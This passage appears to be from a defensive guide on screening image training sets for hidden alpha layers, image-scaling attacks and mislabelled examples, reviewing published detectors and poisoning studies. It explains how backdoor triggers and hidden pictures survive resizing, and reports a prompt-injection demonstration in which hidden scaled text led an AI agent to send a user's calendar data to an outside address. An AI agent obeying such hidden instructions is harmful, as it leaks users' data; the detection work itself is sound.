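The detector misses a hidden layer confined to a grey sign that covers 3 per cent of an otherwise opaque colour photograph. The other 97 per cent of the pixels are identical in both readings, so the overlap for the whole image is at least 97 per cent on every backdrop. Xia and Chen's street scene is a file of this kind, but they report no detector result for it.

Their 5 × 5 "Z" and "K" file would also pass the detector. Three of its 25 pixels are fully opaque, so the overlap is at least 12 per cent on every backdrop, and exactly 12 per cent on a light grey of 0.80. People see only the "K" on white, so a file can deceive a person and still pass the detector, at least on a grid this small.

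Running the detector on each tile would catch the sign, because the surrounding photograph would no longer raise the overlap. It would also flag the empty margin of almost every transparent logo, where the overlap is zero on most backdrops. Ignoring areas where the RGB-only reading is flat would remove many of those false alarms.

### Newer detectors and independent tests

Jiang et al. (2026) combine histogram overlap with an analysis of mean squared error in the alpha channel and report an AUC of 0.998. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack file as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

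A team cannot work out from an AUC alone how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on where it sets the threshold. In the worst case, a detector with an AUC of 0.998 might have to flag 2 per cent of benign files to catch 90 per cent of attack files, and 20 per cent to catch 99 per cent. The real false-alarm rates may be much lower. As with AlphaDog's detector, the result also depends on how many of the benign files were transparent.

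No independent group appears to have tested either detector. Yi and colleagues recommend histograms for video frames but report no results. A useful test would compare several thousand harmless transparent files, including logos, icons, shadows and cut-out photographs, with files containing hidden layers made by several methods, including layers that cover only part of the picture. Until someone publishes such a test, a team can measure the false-alarm rate on its own files by running a detector on a few hundred transparent images that people have already checked in both readings.

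### Running a model on both readings

Comparing pixels cannot show whether a file contains a hidden pram or just an erased background, but an object recognition model often can. The auditor makes two opaque copies of the file, one with the alpha channel dropped and one composited onto the annotators' backdrop, and runs the same model on both. The copies must be opaque because, with the original file, the model's loader determines which picture the model receives.

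McKee and Noever did something similar as a control. They gave ChatGPT a file that shows people an aeroplane but whose stored colours show a mushroom cloud, and ChatGPT described the cloud. When they submitted the aeroplane picture without an alpha layer, ChatGPT described an aeroplane at an airport gate. The visible picture was the same both times, so the difference in the captions came from the hidden layer.

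A classifier's top label can be misleading if its probability is low. In another of McKee and Noever's tests, people saw a baseball field and the hidden picture was a mushroom cloud or volcano. The YOLOv5 classifier's top label was "volcano", with a probability of only 0.06, just ahead of "dromedary" at 0.05. With probabilities that close, a small change to a picture with no hidden layer could also change the top label. The auditor should therefore compare the probabilities as well as the labels.

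Comparing the two readings can flag a file even when the model misidentifies the hidden picture. In McKee and Noever's test with the hidden Ferrari emblem, several captioning models described "a painting of a cow with a cross on it". That caption was wrong, but it was nothing like the visible logos, so the comparison would still have flagged the file.

An image-embedding model doesn't need a fixed list of classes. It turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. The auditor calculates how similar the lists for the two readings are and flags files that score lower than nearly all the harmless transparent files the team has checked. CLIP, one such model, can also compare each reading with the file's label. If "aeroplane" fits the composited reading well but the RGB-only reading badly, the label is probably wrong for the image produced by a loader that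 drops alpha.

If a dataset's annotators draw boxes around objects, the auditor can run an object detector on both readings of each image and compare the boxes. The team would need harmless files with transparency to set a threshold for how much the boxes can differ.

#### What a model can miss

Xia and Chen limited the hidden image's brightness to 0.2, which leaves only about 51 of the 255 levels. Screening models are less reliable on pictures this dark, so it is worth adding a third copy in which the program stretches the RGB-only reading to the full brightness range.

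The comparison will also miss a hidden picture that belongs to the same class as the visible one. An attacker planting a backdoor might hide only a small trigger and leave the main object unchanged. The model would then give both readings the same label, but the tile check would still find a difference where the trigger is.

Harmless files can also get different classifier results depending on whether transparency is applied or ignored, so a person has to look at the files whose results differ. For example, a black logo with black stored in its transparent pixels appears as a logo on a light background when transparency is applied, but as a blank black square when it is ignored. A shoe cut out of a street photo may appear with the whole street behind it when transparency is ignored.

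#### What the reviewer should open

A reviewer needs to see the RGB-only reading beside the composited one, with the contrast stretched so that a dark hidden picture becomes visible.

Viewing the alpha channel by itself as a grey image also helps. In an ordinary logo or cut-out, it looks like a silhouette. In a file designed for a white background whose stored colours are almost black, the displayed pixel value is P ≈ 1 − α, so the alpha channel looks like a photographic negative of the visible picture. The same is true of a scanned signature saved as black ink with varying opacity, but reading only its RGB values gives solid black, not a second picture.

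Noever and McKee suggest switching rapidly between backdrops so that a hidden layer shows through. Transparent areas are easy to spot because they change while opaque areas stay still. The hidden picture is harder to identify this way, especially if it is very dark, so viewing the RGB channels alone is more direct.

### Pass, review or quarantine

In the table below, "review" means a person compares the two readings before the file is used for training. "Quarantine" means the file stays out of the training set while someone investigates it and others from the same source. If a file meets several conditions, the strictest decision applies. The exception is a file whose lowest alpha is 250 or more, which needs further checks only if it should have no transparency at all. The 5 per cent threshold comes from Xia and Chen. A team should set limits for the model comparison using legitimate transparent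 files from its own sources.

| What the checks find | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel is opaque, on every page or frame | Pass | The two readings are identical |
| The lowest alpha value is 250 or higher | Pass | The readings differ by at most 5 levels |
| The readings differ, but the RGB-only one is flat throughout that area | Review | There is no hidden picture, but the loader may still give the model a blank or damaged image |
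| Both readings show the same subject | Review | The file is probably a faded photograph or a cut-out, but a small trigger is possible |
| Histogram overlap is below 5 per cent, with no other sign of a second picture | Review | Small logos and faded photographs often cause this |
| The model gives different answers with low confidence | Review | The disagreement may be noise |
| The readings show two different recognisable subjects | Quarantine | One label cannot be right for both the annotator and the model |
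| A camera photograph or scan has transparency that its source cannot explain | Quarantine | Some program has probably changed the file since capture |
| The screening program cannot decode the file or its alpha channel | Quarantine | The team cannot compare the two readings |

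## Detecting pictures that appear only after resizing

Checking alpha values cannot reveal an image-scaling attack, because the altered file can be fully opaque. The second picture appears only when the loader shrinks the file, which is often necessary because many classifiers accept only one image size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced these attacks and used them to cause obvious errors in the cloud image services of Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent.

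*A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) describes another way to give people and software different pictures, using HDR gain maps. A gain map is extra data in some photographs that tells a high-dynamic-range screen how much to brighten each part of the picture. A person with such a screen sees the brightened version, while software that ignores the map reads only the standard one. The paper deals with content moderation and AI agents, not training sets, but a team can list any files that carry a gain map and review them as it would transparent ones.

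### Why shrinking leaves room for a second picture

When a program shrinks a picture from 256 × 256 to 32 × 32 pixels, each block of 64 source pixels becomes one pixel. The program could average all 64, but many common methods read only a few of them. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified this selective reading as the root cause of image-scaling attacks. In their example, a program shrinks a row of nine pixels with the bilinear method, which blends neighbouring pixels. The first output value is the average of the third and fourth pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six pixels have no effect.

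The number of pixels a method reads depends on its design. These are the most that each one uses when shrinking from 256 × 256 to 32 × 32, if the program does not widen its reading area to suit the reduction:

| Method | Source pixels read for each output pixel | Share of the source picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 4 | 6.3% |
| Bicubic | 16 | 25% |
| Area averaging | 64 | 100% |

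The bicubic method gives most of the weight to the pixels nearest the centre, so the 25 per cent figure overstates its protection. The gaps also grow with the size of the photograph. A 4,000 × 3,000 pixel photograph has about 239 pixels for every pixel in a 224 × 224 copy, and bilinear shrinking may read only four of them.

To see what this allows, take a block of 64 pixels in which 63 are light grey (200) and one is dark (50). A person sees a light area with a speck in it. If the program happens to read only the dark pixel, the model receives 50. If the program averages the whole block, the model receives

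(63 × 200 + 50) ÷ 64 ≈ 198

Suppose resizing averages a block of pixels with a mean brightness of 200 into one pixel. To make that pixel 50, an attacker would have to darken the block by 150 levels on average, and a person would see the change in the large picture. Averaging prevents an attacker from hiding a picture this way because the large picture has to change as much as the small one.

### Poisoning a classifier through resizing

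Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, were the first to study image-scaling attacks as a way to poison training data. They used CIFAR-10, with 40,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for validation. Because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels, Quiring and Rieck enlarged them to 256 × 256 and let the training program shrink them again with TensorFlow's default bilinear method.

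Their first test used a *BadNets*-style backdoor, with a black square in the lower left corner as the trigger. They repeated it with each of the ten classes as the attacker's chosen answer. When 5 per cent of the training data (2,000 pictures) was altered, the model gave the chosen answer for almost every picture with the square. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed.

Quiring and Rieck then hid the square so that it appeared only after shrinking. The attack worked just as well, as one would expect, since the model receives nearly the same small pictures either way. But the hidden square is harder for a reviewer to notice. It left some unusual noise in its corner of the large picture, which they thought a quick check would miss.

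A reviewer can still notice the wrong label if the attacker hides only the square. To disguise the wrong label too, the attacker would have to hide the entire picture, and a change to the whole file is much easier to detect than a small hidden square.

In their second test, Quiring and Rieck repeated the clean-label attack from *Poison Frogs* on 50 randomly chosen pairs of classes. They blended the target picture into correctly labelled ones at 30 per cent strength. The attack succeeded more often as the number of altered pictures grew, as in the original study. Hiding the blend through scaling reduced the attack's success only slightly. The change was spread over the whole picture as noise that was imperceptible even on close inspection.

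The share of altered pictures was high because the researchers did not try to find an efficient trigger. The large pictures were also enlarged from tiny ones, so they lacked the fine detail of real photographs. The experiment is good evidence that hiding changes through scaling does not weaken a poisoning attack, but it is little help in estimating how many files an attacker would need in a dataset of full-size photographs.

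Both tests also assume that the attacker knows the shrinking method and the model's input size. An insider would know both, and an outsider could often guess them, because popular networks use a few common input sizes. Some training programs randomly crop each photograph before shrinking it, which changes the pixels that the shrinking step uses. This would probably disrupt many hidden pictures, but these experiments did not test it.

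### Shrink, enlarge and compare

The simplest detector shrinks a picture exactly as the training loader does, enlarges the result to the original size and compares it with the original. An ordinary photograph loses detail but keeps its main shapes and tones. If shrinking reveals a hidden picture, the enlarged copy will show that picture instead.

In the block with one dark pixel, if the loader reads that pixel, shrinking gives 50 and enlarging gives a block of 64 pixels at 50. The copy differs from the original by 150 levels at 63 of the 64 positions. With area averaging, the copy would differ by only about 2 levels at those positions, and the detector would find almost nothing. The auditor therefore has to use the loader's method and size. A team that plans to publish a dataset doesn't know which loaders other people will use, so it should test several methods and common sizes, such as 224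 and 299 pixels.

*Seeing is Not Believing* proposed two ways to make the comparison. One compares the brightness histograms of the two pictures. The other, colour scattering, measures the average distance from the centre of the picture to the pixels of each brightness value, so it also partly accounts for where the pixels are.

Quiring and Rieck tested both on their poisoned pictures:

| Change | Histograms | Colour scattering |
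|---|---|---|
| Hidden black square | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| Faint blend over the whole picture | 94.5% caught | 48.2% caught |

The figures in the second row are for a limit that wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean pictures. Both methods missed the square because it covers so little of the picture that the shrunk and enlarged copy still closely matches the original. The histogram detector for alpha channels misses a hidden road sign for the same reason.

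Quiring and Rieck also tested an attacker who knew about these detectors and prepared the pictures to avoid them. Detection of the faint blend fell sharply, while the poisoning worked almost as well as before. They concluded that neither method could reliably find clean-label attacks any more.

#### Decamouflage

Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, combined three detectors and flagged a picture if at least two of them did:

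- **Rescaling** shrinks and enlarges the picture, then compares the pixels directly or with SSIM, a score for how similar two pictures are in brightness, contrast and structure.
- **Filtering** replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby, which tends to bring out a hidden picture, and compares the result with the original.
- **Spectrum counting** describes the picture as a sum of waves and counts the bright points in a plot of their strengths. The researchers expected one point for a clean picture and several for an altered one.

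They chose the limits on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 altered pictures. The combined detector was correct for 99.9 per cent of them. When they set the limits for the first two detectors from clean pictures alone, accuracy was still 99.8 per cent. This result is more relevant to an auditor, who will have plenty of clean pictures but probably no examples of the attack.

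The checks took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary desktop computer. At those speeds, running one check on a million pictures would take between about 50 minutes and two days, so screening a large dataset is practical.

Kim and colleagues also examined altered pictures that their detector, Decamouflage, had missed. They submitted some of these to Microsoft Azure, Baidu and Tencent services, which did not recognise most of them as what the attacker had intended. The missed pictures may therefore have been poor attacks, but the paper shows only a handful of examples. All the tests used pictures altered as a whole, and none involved an attacker trying to avoid Decamouflage.

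### The 2023 comparison of detectors

Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, repeated these tests on more varied pictures and added their own detectors. They divided the methods into frequency methods, which look for a regular pattern in the picture's frequency spectrum, and spatial methods, which compare the pixels directly.

The frequency methods work because a program that skips pixels does so at regular intervals. When it shrinks a picture from 256 to 32 pixels across, it reads at about every eighth position, so any changes that control the result must be about eight pixels apart. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels produces peaks 32 steps apart in the frequency spectrum, and the auditor, who knows both sizes, can calculate where they should be. One new method, peak spectrum, measures how strong the spectrum is at those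 places compared with the rest. The other, peak distance, measures how far the strongest peak in each region is from its expected place.

JPEG compression may cause false alarms when a team shrinks photographs by a factor of about eight, because it works in blocks eight pixels wide and can leave a regular pattern. The team should set its detection limits using its own clean JPEGs.

Their new spatial methods try to repair the picture by replacing each pixel that the loader would read with a value based on its neighbours, such as the median. They then compare the repaired picture with the original. A clean photograph hardly changes, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. To find small changes, other versions divide the picture into patches and look for one that the repair changes much more than the rest.

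The test used ImageNet photographs of many sizes, shrunk to 224 × 224. Each combination of library and shrinking method had 585 altered pictures and 585 clean ones. Half of each group was used to set the limits, aiming for 1 per cent false alarms, and the other half was used for testing. The table shows the accuracy of the main methods in three situations: a different picture hidden in the whole file, a hidden picture blended in at 30 per cent strength, and a small black square.

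| Detector | Whole picture | Faint blend | Small square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.0% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Repair with median, compare by SSIM | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Shrink and enlarge, compare histograms | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
| Shrink and enlarge, compare pixels | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |
| Repair, compare the pixels read in each patch | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
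| Decamouflage's darkest-pixel filter, SSIM | 85.2% | 60% or less | 49.8% |
| Colour scattering | 55.9% | 60% or less | 51.6% |
| Decamouflage's spectrum counting | 50.0% | 60% or less | 50.0% |

Half the test pictures were clean, so a detector that flagged nothing would score 50 per cent. Several methods almost always detect a hidden picture that is wholly different from the visible one. Hidden pictures of this kind are the most likely to make an honest annotator's label wrong, so a team worried mainly about mislabelled examples has good tools for finding them.

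The scores for the small square are accuracies, which count clean pictures as well as altered ones, so they overstate how many attacks the methods caught. Quiring and colleagues describe them as a detection rate of 90 per cent for the frequency methods and at least three attacks in four for the spatial ones. Peak spectrum had an accuracy of 89.8 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.07 per cent of the clean pictures, which means that it caught about 81 per cent of the altered ones. The best patch method caught only about 54 per cent.

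False alarms matter more in a real dataset, where altered pictures are likely to be rare. If 1,000 pictures in a million hid a small square, peak spectrum would, at the same rates, flag about 810 of them and 10,700 clean pictures, so only about one flagged picture in 14 would be altered. Requiring at least two of the best three methods to flag a picture produced no false alarms in the test, but caught only 70 per cent of the altered pictures. The test half had fewer than 300 clean pictures, so this rule's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

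The trigger also affected accuracy. Peak spectrum was 93 per cent accurate for a black circle, which was larger than the square, and 79 per cent accurate for a square with a rainbow-like pattern. Using a different one of the three triggers to set the limits made almost no difference, so a team does not need to know the attacker's pattern in advance.

#### Why Decamouflage did worse

Decamouflage's spectrum counting scored 98.9 per cent in its original test but 50 per cent in the 2023 comparison. Quiring and colleagues attribute the drop to clean photographs, which can also have several peaks. That would cause false alarms, but their results show none. The method instead missed every altered picture, so the explanation is incomplete. An adjusted version that learned its limit from the data reached 77 per cent.

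The two groups also disagree about how to compare pixels. Kim and colleagues recommend the mean squared difference but reject PSNR, another common measure of picture quality. PSNR is calculated directly from the mean squared difference and always falls when that difference rises, so the two must separate clean and altered pictures equally well. Quiring and colleagues suspect that Kim and colleagues' result was affected by an integer overflow, an error in which a number becomes too large for the computer to store correctly. Direct pixel comparison did well on whole-picture changes in both studies, so this part of Decamouflage is still useful.

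#### Attackers who know about the detector

The frequency methods were the best against ordinary attacks but failed when the attacker adapted to them. Against whole-picture changes, the accuracy of peak distance fell from 100 to 62 per cent, while the attack still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The altered pictures lost some brightness and contrast, which a reviewer might notice. Against the small square, the accuracy of peak distance fell to 33 per cent, probably because it missed nearly every altered picture and two-thirds of the test set was altered. Peak spectrum also became much less accurate.

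Quiring and colleagues argue that the spatial methods are more robust. Enlarging uses every pixel of the small picture, so whatever appeared after shrinking is still there when the detector makes its comparison. To get past the repair methods, an attacker would also have to change the neighbouring pixels, making the alteration visible. The argument is convincing for whole pictures, although the part about repair methods relies on tests from the 2020 analysis. It is weaker for small changes, where only the patch methods work, and the researchers warn that dividing a picture into patches may introduce a new weakness.

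They recommend using both kinds of detector together. This protects well against a hidden picture that fills the file, even when the attacker is well informed. No method has yet been shown to reliably find a small trigger planted by someone who knows how the team screens its files.

### Safer resizing

A team can also prevent the attack by changing how its loader shrinks pictures. Area averaging weights every source pixel equally, so the model receives a small version of what the reviewer sees. Alternatively, the loader can use the detector's median filter to repair the pixels it is about to read, then shrink the picture as usual.

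A team that relies only on prevention won't learn that someone has tampered with its dataset or that one of its suppliers has sent doctored files. An altered picture passes through the safer loader, its label matches, and the file stays in the collection, where it can still affect anyone who uses a different loader. Detection reveals tampering but will miss some files, so Quiring and colleagues recommend doing both. The detectors have to run on the original files because a shrunk copy no longer contains the pixels they compare.

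Kim and colleagues object that averaging can leave small traces of the hidden picture, because the altered pixels still contribute to the result. They add that changing the resizing method may cause compatibility problems with existing systems, and that the repair filter can reduce picture quality. Area averaging is also slower than the vulnerable methods, but the extra time is modest for a training set because a team can shrink each picture once and save the result. The compatibility problem mainly affects models already in use, which may have learned from pictures shrunk in another way.

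#### What averaging does not prevent

Averaging guarantees that the small picture matches a blurred version of the large one, but a person or a model looking at the large picture may not notice what the blurred version shows. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested pictures in which the broad pattern of light and dark spelled out words. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text, often failed to read the words at 512 × 512 pixels but could read them at 64 × 64. The attack worked for 68 per cent of the 100 test pictures without any defence and 67 per cent with area averaging. JPEG compression and blurring were no more effective as defences.

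The attack succeeds much less often when the resized picture is larger. In a separate test on four commercial models, the average success rate was 59 per cent at 64 × 64 pixels, 18 per cent at 128 × 128 and 7 per cent at 224 × 224. Many photograph classifiers use 224 × 224, so they are probably much less exposed than models that use very small pictures. However, the test only measured whether models could read hidden words. It did not measure whether a classifier would learn from a hidden object, or whether people could see the words in the original picture.

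Zhao and colleagues' detector shrinks each file to three sizes with three methods and flags the file if words repeatedly appear in the small copies but not in the large one. It flagged 28 of 70 altered pictures and none of 70 clean ones, reducing the attack's success rate from 61 to 24 per cent. In a test with 40 altered pictures from an attacker who had adapted to the detector, it reduced the rate from 43 to 15 per cent. Because the first test used only 70 clean pictures, the true false-alarm rate there could be as high as about 4 per cent. An auditor could adapt the idea by running an object classifier on each photograph at several sizes and reviewing those whose labels change, but this would need testing.

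### Are current systems still open to this?

In an August 2020 press release about the defence, Konrad Rieck said that nobody had reported a real attack (TU Braunschweig, 2020). More recent reports describe demonstrations by researchers, but they show that widely used products were still vulnerable years after the first warnings. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes successful attacks on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another company's AI assistant. The large pictures looked harmless, but instructions appeared when the systems shrank them. In one demonstration, the hidden text led an AI agent to send a user's calendar data to an outside email address.

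The security firm published these results in August 2025. The abstract of a later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), names the same products and does not mention a fix. Both accounts are evidence that large companies were still shrinking pictures in unsafe ways in 2025, but neither concerns training data or is evidence that anyone has poisoned a dataset through resizing. The closest experiment on a real task is still the lane-detection backdoor.

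Trail of Bits advises against trying to pick the least vulnerable shrinking method, because the attack is not limited to the common ones. It recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and always show users the picture the model receives. Area averaging is still worth using, because it reads every pixel equally and so removes the cause of the attack. The attacks Trail of Bits describes were on nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic shrinking, which skip pixels, and there is little point in choosing between those. A dataset team usually can't avoid shrinking, since its classifier needs images of a fixed size, but it can show annotators the small picture beside the large one.

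The libraries' default settings have been unsafe in the past. Quiring and colleagues listed those of the versions they examined in 2020:

| Library | Version | Default method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | 4.1 | Bilinear |
| Pillow, used through PyTorch | 6.0 | Bilinear |
| Pillow, used directly | 6.0 | Nearest neighbour |
| TensorFlow | 1.14 | Bilinear |

All three libraries offered area averaging, but none used it by default. The same method can be safe in one library and vulnerable in another, because libraries differ in how much they smooth a picture before shrinking it. The 2023 comparison covered only vulnerable methods, and for Pillow that meant nearest neighbour alone. These library versions are several years old and newer releases may have different defaults, so a team should test the version it has installed.

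An auditor can do this with a picture of random noise, saved as a PNG, in which each pixel is black (0) or white (255) with equal probability. The auditor passes it through the loader and calculates the standard deviation of the output, which measures how widely the values spread around their average. If the loader copies single pixels, the output is still pure black and white, and the standard deviation is about 127.5. Averaging n pixels equally divides this by the square root of n, so

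n ≈ (127.5 ÷ standard deviation)²

For a reduction from 256 × 256 to 32 × 32, a result near 16 means the loader averages all 64 pixels in each block, while a result near 64 means it effectively uses only four of them. The auditor should repeat the test with the dataset's common picture sizes, because at some whole-number ratios the bilinear methods in OpenCV and TensorFlow read just one pixel per block.

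## Finding mislabelled examples by their content

Once a converter has dropped the alpha channel, the only remaining sign of a hidden layer is a mismatch between the picture and its label, such as a pram labelled "aeroplane". Several methods look for such mismatches, and they work whether the cause was a hidden layer, a resizing attack or an annotator's mistake. They have to run on the pixels that the training program receives, because a screening program that composites the original file gets the aeroplane, which matches the label.

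### Confident learning

One of the most widely used methods is confident learning, which needs only the labels and a classifier's predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (*Confident Learning*, 2019) released it as a free software package called cleanlab.

Each picture's prediction must come from a model that was not trained on that picture, because a network that has memorised a wrong label will repeat it. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* reports that, on a version of CIFAR-10 with 39.4 per cent wrong labels, the model's predictions differed from the labels for 39.5 per cent of the pictures after two passes through the data, but for only 0.6 per cent after 40. The usual solution is to divide the dataset into four parts, train a model on three of them, use it to predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every picture has a prediction.

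Suppose this gives the following probabilities for ten pictures, five with each label:

| Given label | Probability of "aeroplane" | Probability of "pram" | Average for the given label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Pram | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.80 |

The averages in the last column become the thresholds. A picture counts as a likely aeroplane if its probability for "aeroplane" is at least 0.70, and as a likely pram if its probability for "pram" is at least 0.80. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins. The program then counts the pictures by given and likely label:

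| Given label | Likely aeroplane | Likely pram | Reaches no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Pram | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The method flags the fifth "aeroplane", which could be a file with a hidden pram. The model rates the first "pram" as slightly more likely to be an aeroplane, but the method doesn't flag it because 0.55 is below the threshold. A simpler rule that flags every disagreement between prediction and label would flag both. Each class has its own threshold because models are often more confident about some classes than others.

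To estimate the number of errors, the program scales each row to add up to the number of pictures with that label. The pram row becomes 0 and 5, and the estimate is one wrong label in ten. The program can then sort the flagged pictures by how far the given label scores below the best alternative.

#### Where hidden layers cause difficulty

The rule that leaves out pictures below every threshold is useful for ordinary cleaning because the model can't confidently assign those pictures to any class. But it may also leave out a hidden mushroom cloud in a dataset with no such class, or a hidden picture that is too dark for the model to recognise. An auditor should also list the pictures whose given label has the lowest probability, even if no other class is a convincing alternative.

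Copies are a bigger problem. If an attacker puts the same hidden pram in 200 "aeroplane" files, each of the four models trains on about 150 of them. It can learn to label this pram an aeroplane and then predict "aeroplane" for the other 50, which matches their wrong label. Nobody seems to have tested this with hidden layers, but it follows from how the method divides the data. An auditor could prevent it by searching the training pixels for near-duplicates before dividing the data and keeping each group of copies in the same part.

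### How many wrong labels it finds

When Northcutt and colleagues changed 20 or 40 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, the version described above flagged 84 to 91 per cent of the wrong labels (its recall), and 67 to 78 per cent of the pictures it flagged had wrong labels (its precision).

Real errors are harder to find than artificial ones. *Find, Count and Fix* tested confident learning on several datasets in 2026, alongside its own method, the label-swap audit. It reports precision, the share of pictures flagged and the true error rate, from which the approximate recall follows:

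| Dataset and type of error | Wrong labels | Confident learning: precision / recall | Label-swap audit: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20.3% | 96% / 97% | 99% / 94% |
| CIFAR-10, combined labels from several people | 8.3% | 92% / 64% | 93% / 51% |
| CIFAR-10H, one person per picture | 5.2% | 83% / 66% | 89% / 24% |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41.3% | 84% / 70% | 96% / 45% |
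| Food-101N, labels from web searches | 19.2% | 46% / 48% | 74% / 50% |

Errors between unrelated classes, such as a pram labelled "aeroplane", are more like the random errors in the first row than the human errors. That is encouraging, but the test used colour photographs, not dark grey ones.

Confident learning did less well in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which used a collection of scanned documents. People reviewed all 40,000 test pages and found wrong or uncertain labels on 11.8 per cent. Confident learning estimated 2 to 6 per cent, depending on the classifier, and with its default settings it found fewer than a quarter of those pages. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), a paper on medical images, also found that the method gains precision but loses considerable recall. A short list of flags is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

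#### Using one training run

Training four extra models takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many alternatives that need only the normal training run. No method was best in every test, but the most reliable one records the model's predictions for each picture after every pass, averages them, and measures how far the given label's score is below the highest score among the other classes. The average includes predictions from the early passes, before the model has memorised the wrong labels.

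The label-swap audit is for teams that receive a finished model and its training data but no record of the training. For each picture, it calculates the gradient, which lists how much each network weight would have to change to fit the label better. Once the network has memorised a wrong label, these changes are very small, but their pattern still reflects both the picture and the label. The audit ignores the size of the changes and compares their pattern with the average pattern for each class. It then replaces the label with the closest other class and flags the picture if the new label fits better. An audit of 5,000 pictures took 14 to 27 seconds on one graphics processor.

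When the wrong labels in a CIFAR-10 test came from similar classes, 96 per cent of the examples flagged by the label-swap audit were mislabelled, compared with 77 per cent for confident learning. The paper is a preliminary version by the team that invented the method, so independent tests would be useful.

### How many innocent flags to expect

Even carefully made public datasets contain many ordinary labelling mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten test sets, then paid online workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong on average. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors overall, but only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10.

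Their figures for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, are minimums because the workers checked only flagged pictures. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a new set of labels for all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Guo (2026) uses these in *Hard or Mislabeled?* to calculate that 11.1 per cent of the original labels are wrong. An earlier relabelling gives 15.7 per cent, and the two sets of new labels disagree about whether the original label is right for 14 per cent of pictures. Some classes overlap so much that careful people label the same picture differently.

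Datasets that mark objects with boxes also leave some objects unlabelled. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) counted 60 per cent more objects in its KITTI pictures than were originally annotated, and 5 per cent more in Cityscapes, partly because it included regions that earlier annotators had deliberately ignored.

To see what this means for an auditor, take a dataset of 100,000 pictures with 200 hidden mislabels. The table applies the 2021 flagging rates and assumes, optimistically, that confident learning also flags all 200:

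| If the dataset is like | Other flags | Of these, ordinary errors | Hidden mislabels among all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,750 | 540 | 1 in 15 |
| ImageNet | 10,880 | 5,830 | 1 in 55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22,350 | 5,850 | 1 in 113 |

The table of given and likely labels can help separate the two kinds of error. For ImageNet's training set, the table's largest counts of suspected errors were for pairs of similar classes, such as "projectile" and "missile" (645 pictures) or "tub" and "bathtub" (539). People rarely confuse aeroplanes with prams, so 50 suspected errors between those two classes would deserve attention. An attacker who hides cars in files labelled "truck" would be harder to spot this way.

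If the team still has the original files, it can also start by checking the flagged pictures that have real transparency. Suppose 2 per cent of the false alarms in the ImageNet-like dataset are transparent files. The group would then contain about 218 false alarms and up to 200 hidden mislabels, so nearly half of it could be mislabelled. The 2 per cent is invented, and the true share may be higher because harmless logos often turn into black squares when a loader drops alpha.

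### Comparing a picture with its neighbours

An embedding model can compare each picture with the rest of the dataset, as well as comparing a file's two readings. A hidden picture of a pram should have ordinary pictures of prams as its nearest neighbours. If it is labelled "aeroplane" but eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "pram", the "aeroplane" label is probably wrong.

*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) introduced a well-known version called SimiFeat. Its simpler form flags a picture when its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours. Another form ranks pictures by how well their labels agree with their neighbours' and uses a separate cutoff for each class. According to *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), the ranking form was consistently better, but the results depend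 heavily on the embedding model and the distance measure.

The embedding should not come from the classifier under investigation if that classifier has trained for long. In *Find, Count and Fix*, 39.4 per cent of the pictures were mislabelled. A vote among ten neighbours marked 45 per cent as suspect after two training passes, but only 9 per cent after 40, because training had moved the mislabelled pictures closer to others with the same label. A general-purpose model that has never trained on these labels avoids this problem.

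*Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023) instead trains an embedding on the dataset's pictures without using the labels. Its method, SelfClean, doubled the average precision of earlier approaches on known errors in ImageNet and Food-101N. Average precision measures how consistently the wrong labels appear near the top of a ranked list. SelfClean also searches for near-duplicates, which addresses the problem of repeated hidden pictures. For datasets with captions instead of fixed classes, *LEMoN* (2024) compares the neighbours of both the picture and its text.

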